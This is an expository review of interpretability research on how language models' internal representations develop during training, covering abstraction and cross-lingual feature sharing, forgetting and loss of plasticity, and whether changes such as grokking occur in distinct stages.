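In abstraction, a network forms a general representation from what several specific ones share, such as VERTEBRATE from the backbone common to DOG and CAT. Several studies of language models report development in this direction, from detectors for word fragments to detectors for whole grammatical classes. This seems to be the opposite of learning broad distinctions first. To show abstraction convincingly, a study must establish both that the later features are more general and that the network formed them from the earlier ones.

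### Grammar in three language models

The most detailed evidence comes from Bayazit and colleagues, who used crosscoders to follow features through the training of Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and the multilingual BLOOM-1B, which have about a billion weights each. They tested the models on subject-verb agreement, such as whether a model gives "have" a higher probability than "has" after "The octopi". Pythia's accuracy rose from about 50 per cent (chance) after 128 million training tokens to above 90 per cent after 4 billion. The main Pythia crosscoder had 16,384 features and covered the middle layer after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens.

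To find the features that matter for agreement, the study compares the model's preference for the wrong verb with and without each feature:

m = log p(wrong) − log p(right)

IE = m(feature ablated) − m(feature intact)

IE stands for indirect effect. If the model gives "has" a probability of 0.2 and "have" 0.4, m is −0.69. If ablating a feature makes the two equally likely, m rises to 0 and the feature's indirect effect is 0.69. The relative indirect effect at checkpoint c is that checkpoint's share of the total:

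RelIE(c) = |IE(c)| / Σ |IE|

The sum runs over the checkpoints, so effects of 1.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Ablating thousands of features one at a time would be slow, so Bayazit and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients. They then took the ten most important features at each checkpoint and labelled them by reading the texts that activated them most strongly, without seeing the relative effects. Some of the results for Pythia were:

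| Feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fragment "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Nouns ending in "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

A detector for "-ans" can help with subject-verb agreement because many words with that ending are plural, but it covers only a few of the words that need a plural verb. Features that gained influence later cover whole classes of nouns. Much of this change came after accuracy had levelled off. Many of the 100 most important features mattered after both 4 billion and 286 billion tokens of training, but others mattered at only one of those points.

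The gradient estimates seem sound. In crosscoders that compared two checkpoints at a time, the researchers ablated the top ten features for each type of sentence and measured the damage at both checkpoints. The relative indirect effect predicted the ratio of the damage with an average rank correlation of about 0.95 in both Pythia and OLMo, compared with 0.79 in Pythia and 0.84 in OLMo for the relative decoder norm. So the models' reliance on these features did shift during training.

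### Whether the later features are more general

The labels are weaker evidence than the ablations. One of the study's lists describes the "-ans" feature as responding to the fragment "in various contexts", while another describes it as appearing "typically in names". If the feature mostly fires on names such as "Evans", it's hardly a plural detector. Labels based on the strongest examples also don't show how many other tokens activate a feature, so they can't establish that one feature fires on more tokens than another.

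The trend has exceptions. Detectors for nouns formed from verbs gained influence late in Pythia, but in OLMo such a detector mattered only at the earliest of three checkpoints. Its share of influence was 1.00 at 4 billion tokens and 0.00 at both 33 billion and 3,048 billion. The features specific to Pythia's last checkpoint also include detectors for newlines and first names, which aren't obviously more abstract than a detector for "-ists". A few such cases matter because the sample is only ten features from each of three checkpoints. The crosscoder also represents the finished model less well than the early one. Replacing Pythia's activations with their reconstructions raised the loss by 0.03 nats at 1 billion tokens and by 0.54 nats at 286 billion.

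Even if every label is right, these results don't show that the late features developed from the early ones. The detector for nouns formed from verbs may have developed independently of the one for "-ans". A crosscoder would also have trouble showing such a connection. If a feature fired on "-ans" at first and gradually spread to all plurals, the crosscoder would need two entries for it, just as it would if the network had discarded one feature and learned a separate one.

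### Features shared between languages

Comparing languages is a cleaner test, since "house" and "casa" have the same meaning but are spelled very differently. A feature that responds to both words is more general than one that responds to only one of them, in that it is invariant to translation.

In BLOOM, Bayazit and colleagues found that the important early features included one for the French word "et". By 6 billion tokens, the model had a detector for relative pronouns such as "who" and "that" in five languages. They also counted how many of their ten most important features for number agreement pairs of languages shared. Among English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, this overlap dipped slightly between 6 and 55 billion tokens, then rose well above its starting level by 341 billion. They interpreted the rise as single-language features consolidating into shared ones.

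Their own annotations make this reading doubtful. At least seven features specific to the last checkpoint appear in the lists for both English and French. Two are labelled as responding to punctuation or brackets, and the other five have no interpretable function. A detector for plural nouns in six languages, including Arabic and Hindi, was present at 6 billion tokens but had almost no effect by 341 billion (0.83, 0.14, 0.03). Features for things like verb endings in Hindi, which made up 2 per cent of the data, mostly remained specific to that language.

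Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025), in *How LLMs Learn*, studied a model with 1.8 billion weights, trained mainly on English and Japanese. They fitted a separate sparse autoencoder to the middle layer at each of six checkpoints and called a feature English or Japanese if at least 90 per cent of the text that activated it most was in that language. Most features were mixed at first. By the middle of training, more belonged to a single language, and later the number of mixed features increased again.

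At step 100, the mixed features fired on apparently random fragments. At step 10,000, typical features responded to single words, such as "known" or the Japanese for "equipment". In the finished model, one mixed feature fired where a text defines a term, whether in English or in Japanese. The automatic language labels don't distinguish incoherent features from shared ones, so the evidence for late sharing comes from the 100 features, out of 32,768, that the researchers classified by hand at each checkpoint. The separate dictionaries also can't show whether an English feature and a Japanese one merged or a new feature replaced both.

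The final version of the study, *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (Inaba, Kamoda and colleagues, 2025), adds that the shared features are concentrated in the middle layers and that larger models have more of them. The researchers also inserted parts of the finished model's representations into a half-trained model and found that the bilingual parts had a large effect on performance.

Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, reached a similar conclusion without any dictionaries. For each of 200 concepts, such as "earthquake", they found the 500 neurons in BLOOM-560M that best predicted it in each language. By the end of training, pairs of languages shared about a sixth of these neurons on average, with the most overlap in the middle layers. Overlap was low early in training, but this doesn't establish that the model started with separate representations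 for each language, because a network with no neurons for these concepts would also score low.

Their second experiment fills this gap. They set the 500 neurons found from Spanish earthquake sentences to the values typical of such sentences, then let the model write from an empty prompt. At step 10,000, it wrote about earthquakes, mainly in Spanish. At step 400,000, it still wrote about earthquakes, but mostly in English. The neurons therefore represented both the concept and the language at first, and later mostly the concept. Consistent with this, a probe could identify a text's language well from every layer at step 1,000, but by step 400,000 its accuracy had dropped to 57 per cent in the first layer and had also declined in the middle layers.

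This is the best evidence for abstraction in these language studies, though "language-neutral" might be too strong. Concepts found in other languages tended to be expressed in English or Chinese, the most common languages in the training data, and neurons identified using Swahili never produced Swahili. Sharing more representations across languages also doesn't necessarily make a model's answers more consistent. *Alignment without Transfer* (2026) measured how consistently multilingual models answer the same factual questions in different languages. For languages with the same script, consistency reached 0.75 to 0.80 after 2 billion tokens and barely changed afterwards, while accuracy and the alignment of representations continued to improve.

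Riemenschneider and Frank explain the sharing of features across languages by limited capacity, since a model that stores "earthquake" once has more room for other things. On this account, larger models should be under less pressure to share, yet Inaba and colleagues found more bilingual features in larger models. Larger models also learn more from the same text, so the comparison isn't decisive, but it is a reason to look for a mechanism that doesn't depend on limited capacity.

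### Why representations merge

van Rossem and Saxe (2024), in *When Representations Align*, propose one. They divide a network at a hidden layer into an encoder, which turns inputs into hidden vectors, and a decoder, which turns hidden vectors into outputs. Suppose two inputs require the same output, and the network already gets one of them right. If training moves the other input's hidden vector towards the first, its output improves as well, because a smooth decoder gives similar outputs for nearby vectors. Two inputs that require different outputs have to move apart instead.

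The deep linear theory's equations for c and d give a simple version of the argument. Here c is how strongly the encoder transmits the difference between two inputs, and d is how strongly the decoder passes it on. If the two outputs should be the same, training drives the product cd to zero. Because c² − d² stays constant, only one of the two factors can reach zero, unless they started out equal.

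| Start (c, d) | End (c, d) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.5) | (0, 0.4) | The hidden vectors merge |
| (0.5, 0.3) | (0.4, 0) | The decoder ignores the difference |

Both networks give the right answers, but only the one in the first row has formed a common representation. Two inputs therefore don't always merge when they require the same output. The encoder must also start out transmitting their difference more weakly than the decoder does. This is likely in the later layers of a network with small starting weights, because each layer shrinks the difference and a later layer has more layers in its encoder than in its decoder. Van Rossem and Saxe derive a corresponding condition for any smooth, flexible network, if the two hidden vectors start close together.

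Van Rossem and Saxe tested the theory on exclusive or, a task with four possible inputs in which the answer is 1 if exactly one of two binary digits is 1, and 0 otherwise. With small starting weights, a 20-layer network merged each pair of inputs that had the same answer, as predicted. A two-layer network merged only one pair. For images of handwritten digits, the predicted distances between hidden vectors had a correlation of 0.70 with the actual distances. The theory deals with two inputs at a time, and van Rossem and Saxe see no clear way to extend it to large datasets.

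### From a tree to an automaton

*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* shows the most striking effect of merging, in recurrent networks that track whether a string of digits contains an odd number of ones. Van Rossem and Saxe trained one on all strings of up to ten digits, treated each distinct hidden vector as a state, and counted the states during training.

At first there were few, since small random weights put nearly all strings in about the same place. The states then multiplied until almost every string had its own, as in a complete tree, which for strings of up to ten digits has 2,047 nodes. In effect, the network had memorised the training data. Around the time that the training error reached zero, states began to merge, and the network suddenly became accurate on strings of every length tested, up to 10,000 digits. (The delay resembles grokking, in which a network generalises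 long after fitting its training data.)

Merging hidden states can let the network handle strings of any length. If the strings 1 and 111 come to have the same hidden vector, then so must 10 and 1110, because the next vector depends only on the current one and the next digit. The same is true of every longer pair made by adding the same digits to both strings. If enough states merge, each new digit takes the network from one existing state to another, and it never reaches a state it hasn't been trained on. The network is then a finite automaton, and a string of 10,000 digits is no harder for it than one of ten.

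In this setting, the encoder is the steps the network has already taken and the decoder is the steps still to come. Two strings can merge only if they require the same output after every continuation in the training data, and if

C < N × G^(n − m)

Here m is the length of the shorter string, n the length of the shortest continuation, N the number of continuations, G the factor (below 1) by which each step initially shrinks differences, and C a constant that depends on the network. For a given N, longer strings merge more easily because their differences have had more steps in which to shrink. Small starting weights and plenty of data also help strings merge.

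The experiments support this, since all 103,460 pairs that merged agreed on every future output. Short strings mostly kept separate states, so the final automaton had many more than the two states the task needs, but it computed the same function. With large starting weights or too little data, the network fitted the training set with a tree and stayed at chance accuracy on strings of 100 digits.

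It is much less clear whether the same thing happens inside language models. The paper also reports on a one-layer transformer trained on modular subtraction, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. Its attention patterns first multiplied and then merged, but its hidden vectors didn't. The theory also doesn't fit translation neatly, because English and Spanish sentences about earthquakes need different next words, so their vectors shouldn't merge completely. At most, the theory suggests that the vectors could come to share a part that represents earthquakes, while another part keeps the languages separate. The neuron experiments are compatible with this, but don't test the mechanism.

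### The apparent conflict with broad-to-fine learning

In the theory of Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, networks learn to separate animals from plants before they separate canaries from salmon, but in the studies above, narrow features give way to broader ones. Some of this disagreement comes from different definitions of "general". Malashin and colleagues, who found that image classifiers learn superclasses early, judged generality by the category tree, while the bilingual studies use invariance to translation. A model could distinguish animals from plants within its first few thousand steps and still take much longer to treat "dog" and "perro" alike.

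Whether a network appears to have learned general or specific features also depends on how its representations are measured. In the deep linear network at time 2, the canary's hidden vector is 0.32 from the salmon's and 0.83 from the oak's, so anyone who measures distances will conclude that the network has mainly learned a broad distinction. But a sparse autoencoder with four entries, one active at a time, could perfectly reconstruct the vectors for the canary, salmon, oak and rose by giving each item its own entry. Its dictionary would contain a canary feature and a salmon feature but no animal feature. With only two entries, the same activations would yield something like "animal" and "plant".

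Tasks also differ in whether they favor merging inputs. In the linear example, each living thing has its own set of properties, so training does not push the network to represent any two of them identically. Strings such as 1 and 111 look different but always need the same answer, and "vans" and "students" likewise need the same answer for grammatical agreement. Predicting text creates pressure both to distinguish inputs and to merge them, so a language model probably separates some and merges others.

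In a single run, the parity network first represented all the strings together, then separated them until the training error reached zero, and then merged them into a few groups. Measurements taken only before or only after that point would have shown just the splitting or just the merging. The bilingual model's features similarly went from mixed to single-language and back to mixed, but its early mixed features were incoherent rather than general.

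These distinctions resolve most of the conflict, but not all of it. In the linear theory, when training starts from small weights, the representations of the canary and the salmon only move apart. In the parity network, the representations of the strings move apart and then come together, so the linear theory can't describe all of training even on a task this simple. Van Rossem and Saxe explain the temporary separation by letting the two hidden vectors change at different speeds, so that one gets ahead of the other before they converge.

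For language models, the two accounts also predict opposite mistakes. A model that learns broad distinctions first should overgeneralise, as the linear network does when it predicts that salmon can fly. It might treat most words ending in "s" as plural and write "the bus are". A model that starts with detectors for fragments should undergeneralise. It would handle "vans" correctly but fail on a plural whose ending it has no detector for. Testing subject-verb agreement on rare and invented nouns at closely spaced early checkpoints would show which mistake comes first.

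The existing evidence is mixed on whether a language model starts using a broad grammatical class before or after it has detectors for the members. He and colleagues could read all 35 of their word categories from Pythia-160M's readout by step 1,000, or about 2 billion tokens. In Pythia-1B, some detectors for classes of noun gained most of their influence on agreement only after 4 billion tokens. Those results come from different models and layers, and a category can be readable long before the model uses it. None of these studies measured both the distances between categories and the effects of single features at the same checkpoints of one network, so the order is still unknown.

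## Loss of representations during training

In Pythia-1B, a detector for the fragment "-ans" had its greatest influence on grammatical agreement early in training and much less by the end. Whether the network lost this feature depends on which of four meanings "lost" has, and each meaning needs a different test.

| Kind of loss | What has happened | Test | Relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased | The network no longer extracts the information | A newly trained probe does no better than on an untrained network | About as slow as the first time |
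| Hidden | The information remains, but the old readout misreads it | The old readout fails and a new one succeeds | Fast |
| Unused | The information remains, but the output doesn't depend on it | A probe succeeds, but ablation changes nothing | Fast |
| Missed | The measuring tool no longer finds the information | Another tool finds it, and ablating it still does damage | Unnecessary |

A property has been "erased" when it has become as hard to read from the activations as it was before training. This definition doesn't require every trace to be gone, because a transformer almost always gives different prompts different activation vectors.

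### Catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp fall in performance on an old task after a network trains on a new one. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) trained image classifiers on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five, with a separate output layer for each set. They measured changes in representations with centered kernel alignment (CKA) and found that training on the second task barely changed the layers near the input but changed those near the output a lot. Resetting the layers nearest the output to their weights from before the second task significantly raised accuracy on the first task, while resetting those nearest the input raised it much less.

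They also trained a new linear readout for the first task on the activations that remained after the second:

| | Before second task | After | With new readout | New readout on untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 87% | 48% | 80% | 45% |
| ResNet | 77% | 59% | 76% | 42% |
| VGG | 80% | 59% | 79% | 54% |

Most of the lost ability was therefore still recoverable from the network's representations. However, the new readout could use every part of the network, and it relied more on earlier layers than a readout trained before the second task did, so the last layers may have lost information that earlier ones kept.

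Forgetting was worst when the two tasks were moderately similar. If the network's features for the two tasks don't overlap, a gradient step on one doesn't change performance on the other. If the tasks are nearly identical, a step on one improves performance on both.

### Hidden facts in language models

Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained language model on a narrower set of text, which often damages abilities it already had. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) argues that such models often keep the knowledge and lose only "task alignment", roughly the ability to apply that knowledge to earlier tasks.

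Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, show one way this can happen. They pretrained a transformer on facts about invented people in two groups, A and B, whose answers didn't overlap. If people in A came from Boston or Paris, for example, those in B came from Lima or Oslo. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers all came from B's list, with none of A's facts in the data. Recall of A's facts collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and then slowly declined.

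Questions about home towns share most of their wording, so their inputs overlap, and each step on a new person also moves the hidden vectors for the old ones. If α is the shared overlap and δ̄ the average error gradient on the new facts, all the old hidden vectors move at nearly the same rate:

dh/dt = −α δ̄

This common shift favours B's answers for everyone. Suppose that for someone from Boston the logits are 5 for Boston, 2 for Paris and 1 for Lima. If the shift adds 6 to Lima's logit, it becomes 7 and the model answers "Lima". Boston's logit is still higher than Paris's, and subtracting the 6 restores the right answer.

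The recovery depends on a normalisation step that fixes the length of the hidden vector. Because the length is fixed, a large shift shrinks the part of the vector that identifies the person. Once the model has learned to use that part for the new people, a smaller shift lowers the loss, so training reduces the shift and many of the old answers return. Meanwhile, changes specific to each fact accumulate and cause the final decline. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the average change in the logits of A's facts, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

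OLMo 2 1B, a public language model, went through the same three phases when it was fine-tuned on random answers about invented people. When the new facts were about real products and their manufacturers, it never recovered its recall of the old facts. But removing the strongest direction from the update to each weight matrix restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size made no difference. Facts that seem permanently lost can therefore still be present in the model. This was only one model, and the two sets of new facts differed in several ways.

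### Slow erosion

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied much longer fine-tuning. They used the Random Hierarchy Model, in which different expansions of a symbol are interchangeable. In their main experiment, they pretrained transformers on a grammar with six expansions per symbol and fine-tuned them on text that used only three. The models soon stopped producing the deleted expansions. But when a deleted expansion appeared earlier in the text, the models still treated it as a synonym of the others and used it to predict what came next. This ability lasted for orders of magnitude more steps than the ability to produce the deleted expansions.

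The two kinds of loss also depended differently on the learning rate, η. With Adam, each step moves a weight by about η. If all the steps go the same way, the weight moves a distance of about ηt in t steps, but if their directions are random, it moves only about η√t. The number of steps needed to cover a distance d is therefore

t ≈ d/η for consistent steps, and t ≈ d²/η² for random ones.

At a tenth of the learning rate, systematic changes take ten times as long, and changes caused by noise in the updates take a hundred times as long. The loss of output followed the first pattern and the loss of representations followed the second. This suggests that noise eroded the representations, rather than training systematically removing them.

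The relearning test gave a matching result in a model pretrained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. The model stopped writing French well before step 100, but its French representations began to degrade only after step 100. The model recovered French immediately if French text returned to the training data before the degradation began, but relearned it much less well if the text returned afterwards.

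Both studies describe a fast, reversible loss followed by slow erosion, but they explain the erosion differently. Palit and colleagues think each old fact drifts towards the answers of the new facts it most resembles. If so, the erosion time should be roughly proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, whereas it should be roughly proportional to 1/η² if noise causes the erosion. Repeating their experiment at several learning rates would help decide between these explanations.

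The training method may also affect how much is lost. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compared two ways of adapting the language model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to science questions. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, disrupted more of the model's existing circuits than reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. But the model learned the new task more slowly with reinforcement learning, so a fair comparison needs checkpoints that perform equally well on that task.

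### Abilities that appear and fade

A network can also lose an ability while its training data stay the same. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023), Singh, Chan and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of eight labelled images of handwritten characters, followed by one image to classify. Three of the eight showed the same character as the last image, so the network could copy their label. Since each character had the same label throughout training, the network could also memorise the labels.

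Singh and colleagues tested whether the network copied labels from the sequence by showing it two characters and randomly labelling one 0 and the other 1 in each sequence. Accuracy rose well above chance (50 per cent) but later fell, while the training loss kept decreasing and the network relied increasingly on memorised labels. Copying had looked permanent in an earlier study with the same settings because that study stopped after 500,000 steps, before the peak.

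The test compares only the labels 0 and 1, so even a weak tendency to copy should keep accuracy above 50 per cent. The fall in accuracy is therefore good evidence that copying had largely stopped affecting the output, but it doesn't show whether the copying mechanism had broken down or was merely unused. Retraining the network on randomly labelled sequences and measuring how quickly copying returns would help to distinguish these possibilities.

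Singh and colleagues suggest that the two strategies compete inside the network. Penalising large weights seemed to prevent the loss of copying. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) found that copying also persisted when the labelled examples included the exact image to be classified. Whether copying fades therefore depends partly on which strategy the data favour in the long run.

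### Loss of plasticity

A network that loses plasticity becomes worse at learning new tasks, whether or not it has forgotten old ones. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), an early version of work by Dohare and colleagues, links the loss of plasticity to growing weights, more dead units and a lower effective rank, each of which explains part of it.

A dead unit outputs zero for every input. If its nonlinearity replaces negative values with zero, the unit also passes back no gradient, so its incoming weights normally stop changing. It can recover if earlier layers change its inputs. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) describes duplicate units as a second problem. Two units with the same incoming and outgoing weights receive the same gradients and stay identical, so the layer behaves as if it had one fewer unit.

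Effective rank measures how many directions a layer's activations spread over. In one version, pᵢ is the share of the variance along the i-th principal direction, and

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Two directions with equal variance give 2, while shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give 1.4.

Inactive units are easy to miscount. *Plasticine* (2025) gives a common measure, the fraction of units with a positive activation on a given input. If different inputs activate different groups of ten units in a layer of 100, the layer scores 10 per cent even if none of its units is dead. The number of units counted as dead also depends on the test inputs, because a larger set is more likely to contain something that activates a given unit. In one experiment in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025), the number of dead units fell during training partly because the test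 set grew from 5 to 100 classes of images.

Loss of plasticity also complicates the relearning test. A network with many dead units may relearn an old task slowly even if it still represents everything the task requires. Researchers therefore need to compare relearning speed with how fast the same network learns a new task of similar difficulty.

### Layer 11 of Pythia-160M

Stecher and colleagues report a case that is harder to classify. In layer 11, the last layer of Pythia-160M, the number of active dictionary features fell from 612 at step 80,000 to 39 at step 120,000, while loss on text the model hadn't trained on kept falling.

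The layer's raw activations also changed between step 80,000 and the end of training. Their effective rank fell from 84 to 13 and the largest activation fell from 108 to 15, while the average length of the activation vectors rose from 62 to 108.

Effective rank can fall without any loss of information. Suppose a layer has 100 directions, each with a variance of 1, so its effective rank is 100. If the variance of one direction grows to 1,000, the effective rank drops to about 2, though the other 99 directions carry the same information as before.

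By the end of training, the dictionary had stopped working. Replacing the layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions harmed the model's predictions more than replacing them all with their average. Stecher and colleagues describe the 37 or so remaining features as firing on every token, but that can't be exactly right, because the dictionary allows only 32 active features per token.

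Stecher and colleagues attribute the dictionary's failure to a combination of low effective rank, the disappearance of unusually large activations, and a rotation of the remaining variance into the directions that the unembedding vectors read. Low rank alone doesn't explain the failure, since effective rank fell to 6 in layer 11 of the larger Pythia-410M, where the dictionary still worked. Nor was the dictionary undertrained. With ten times the training budget, it had 38 active features, and its reconstructions were still hardly better than the average activation.

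The model computes every prediction from layer 11, and its predictions improved during what they call an extinction event, so the layer can't have lost most of the information it needs to predict text. The evidence best supports the view that this kind of dictionary could no longer describe the layer. Some individual features may also have disappeared, which an average loss wouldn't reveal. Probes for specific properties, trained on the raw activations at steps 80,000 and 120,000, would help settle this, as would dictionaries that allow a different number of active features.

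Stecher and colleagues count 366,000 firings from features that died after step 10,000 in Pythia-160M, compared with 136,000 in Pythia-410M, and they note that layer 11 inflates the first figure. If the dictionary merely failed to detect features that the model still had, many of those features did not actually die.

### Whether loss can help

Stecher treats deletion as more than a by-product of other changes and lists benefits that researchers have proposed for forgetting in cognitive systems, such as efficient storage and better decisions. Forgetting could also benefit neural networks. Dropping a feature from a crowded layer can reduce interference among the remaining features, and the parity networks could handle strings of any length only after they stopped distinguishing many equivalent strings.

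Ramasesh and colleagues trained a ResNet on five classes for 90 epochs, then on five others for 90, then on the first five again for 90. It ended up more accurate on the first five than a ResNet trained on them for all 270 epochs. Forgetting the first five may have helped, but the gain may also have come entirely from useful features the network learned from the other images.

Luo and colleagues could run a better test by pulling the weights towards their pretrained values during fine-tuning, to preserve the representations of deleted rules. If losing those representations helps, networks that keep them should do worse on the remaining grammar. If the loss is only a by-product of noise, as Luo and colleagues argue, preventing it should make little difference. The pull also restricts learning in general, so the experiment would need a control that restrains the weights equally without preserving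 those representations. It should also include later tasks, because a network that has discarded distinctions may do well on its current task but learn the next one more slowly.

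## Whether representations change in stages

A stage is a period of training in which a network changes in a distinct way, bounded by a transition that appears at about the same time in more than one independent measure. The claim that a network develops in stages fails if the same kind of change continues across the supposed boundary, or if the transition appears at different times in measures computed in different ways. A sudden rise in a test score doesn't establish a stage, because the score is only one measure and doesn't show how the network was changing before or after the rise.

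Plotting training on a logarithmic axis can make a gradual change look like a sudden transition. Suppose a feature's strength at step t is 1 − e^(−t/1000), so that it grows fastest at step 0 and steadily slows. Its strength is 0.12 at step 128, 0.40 at step 512, 0.63 at step 1,000, 0.86 at step 2,000 and 0.98 at step 4,000. On a logarithmic axis, which researchers usually use and which matches the spacing of Pythia's early checkpoints, this looks like a sharp rise centred on step 1,000, although the feature's growth did not speed up there.

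### Jumps created by the score

The debate about sudden changes was first about model size, not training time. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and some abilities seemed to appear abruptly at a certain size. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many of these jumps result from how the abilities are scored. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their argument, accuracy and exact match jump while the underlying token probabilities improve smoothly.

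Exact-match scoring can make steady improvement look sudden. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If errors are independent and the probability of getting each token right rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the probability of a correct answer stays near zero at first, going from 0.001 to 0.03, and then jumps to 0.35.

In reply, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested this on checkpoints by rescoring two multiple-choice exams with continuous measures, such as the probability the model gave to the correct option. Both these scores and accuracy improved only once the training loss had fallen below a certain value, so all-or-nothing scoring can't fully explain the delayed improvement on those exams. But a flat curve that starts to rise is weaker evidence of a transition than a curve that jumps.

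Average scores can also hide sudden improvements. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that results from different random seeds can fall into two separate groups even when the overall trend is gradual. If ten models each acquire an ability abruptly but at different training steps, their average score rises gradually. The shape of a score curve, whether sharp or smooth, is therefore not enough to determine what happened inside the network.

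### Grokking

In grokking, a network's accuracy on new examples suddenly rises long after it has fitted its training data. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what small transformers had learned when they grokked modular addition. The trained networks add numbers by combining rotations. For example, to add 9 and 5 on a 12-hour clock, 9 is a rotation of 270 degrees and 5 is a rotation of 150. These add up to 420 degrees, which is 60 after subtracting a full turn, or 2 o'clock.

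Once the researchers knew the mechanism, they could look for it at earlier checkpoints. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends the method to related tasks, describes two measures. Restricted loss measures how well the generalising circuit performs by itself, and excluded loss tracks the memorised answers. These measures divide training into memorisation, the formation of the generalising circuit, and a cleanup in which the network removes the memorised answers. Test accuracy jumps only during the cleanup, after restricted loss has begun to fall.

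A gradual change can produce this jump because the network gives the answer with the largest logit. Suppose that, for sums the network hasn't seen, memorisation adds 6 to the logit of some wrong answer, while the amount the general circuit adds to the right answer's logit grows steadily from 0 to 10. The network switches to the right answer when that amount passes 6.

Grokking meets most of the definition of stagewise change. Its three periods involve different kinds of change, and separate measures reveal them. But the periods partly overlap, and the most visible event, the jump in accuracy, doesn't mark a boundary between any two of them. The periods also depend on the set-up. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that researchers have produced or eliminated grokking by controlling the size of the starting weights. It also notes that measures like those used to track the three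 periods normally come from analyzing the finished mechanism. They would therefore miss a mechanism that the network built and later abandoned.

### When features form in Pythia

Nobody has worked out the full mechanism of a language model, so studies of larger models have to use more general measures. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using 32 checkpoints of each model. They measured a feature's strength at each checkpoint by the length of its decoder vector.

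Most features followed one of two patterns. Some existed in the untrained network, dipped and recovered around step 128, and then gradually decayed. The others began to form around step 1,000 and peaked at many different times. Some of these formed abruptly and others slowly. In the first two layers of Pythia-160M, most features were present from the start.

Ge and colleagues tested whether complex features come later by having another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, rate the complexity of 100 of the newly formed features from 1 (a single word) to 5 (varied contexts with a common theme). The ratings correlated at 0.31 with the step at which each feature peaked, which is unlikely to be chance but accounts for only about 10 per cent of the variation. Features that peaked late may also have formed early, since one that formed at step 1,000 and kept growing would peak at the end of training.

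Classifying features by simple rules showed a clearer order of appearance in Pythia-6.9B. Features that respond to the previous token appeared around steps 1,000 to 5,000, and features for repeated patterns appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. The second range is surprisingly late, because the formula of Aoyama and colleagues puts Pythia's induction heads at about step 390. Both dates could be right, since an attention head and a dictionary feature in the middle layer are different things, but it would be unwise to treat either as the date when the model learned to copy.

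Ge and colleagues propose that training has a statistical-learning phase followed by a feature-learning phase. In the first, the model's predictions quickly come to match how often each token occurs and how often each token follows another. Features form afterwards, as the model reduces its loss further. They support this with a measure of how much room each feature has,

Dᵢ = ‖dᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (d̂ᵢ · dⱼ)²

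where dᵢ is the feature's decoder vector, d̂ᵢ is the same vector scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all features. Three equally long vectors at 120 degrees to each other in a plane have a D of 2/3 each, which adds up to the plane's two dimensions. If all three pointed the same way, the total would be 1. In both Pythia models, the total fell at first and then rose around the time that new features began to form.

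The decoder directions of newly formed features also turned sharply around step 1,000, becoming almost perpendicular to their earlier directions, but this adds little further evidence for stages. These features had barely formed before then, and the crosscoder keeps a small decoder vector even for an absent feature, so the earlier directions may mean very little. The turn and the growth in length could therefore be two measurements of the same event.

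The output statistics come from the model's predictions, not the crosscoder, so they are a more independent measure. The claim that features are missing early on is harder to support. A probe by He and colleagues could already read grammatical number from Pythia-6.9B by step 512. A crosscoder may miss such an early feature if the feature later fires on somewhat different tokens. It would be safer to say that few of the final features have formed in the first phase than to say that no features have.

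### Expansion and compression

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured how the last layer's activations spread out in Pythia and OLMo-2 models. One of their measures is effective rank. The other is the exponent α in

σᵢ ∝ i^(−α)

where σᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal direction. With four directions and α = 1, the variances are in the ratio 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, and the effective rank is 3.5. With α = 2, they are in the ratio 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, and it is 2.4. A larger α therefore means that fewer directions hold most of the variance.

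The loss fell almost steadily, but the effective rank of the representations changed direction twice. It dropped during warm-up, while the learning rate was still increasing from its low starting value. It then grew two- to threefold in what Li and colleagues call the entropy-seeking phase, and fell again in the compression-seeking phase. The same pattern appeared with different datasets and in intermediate layers. The number of phases may not be fixed, though, because the larger OLMo-2 model showed signs of further expansion and compression late in training.

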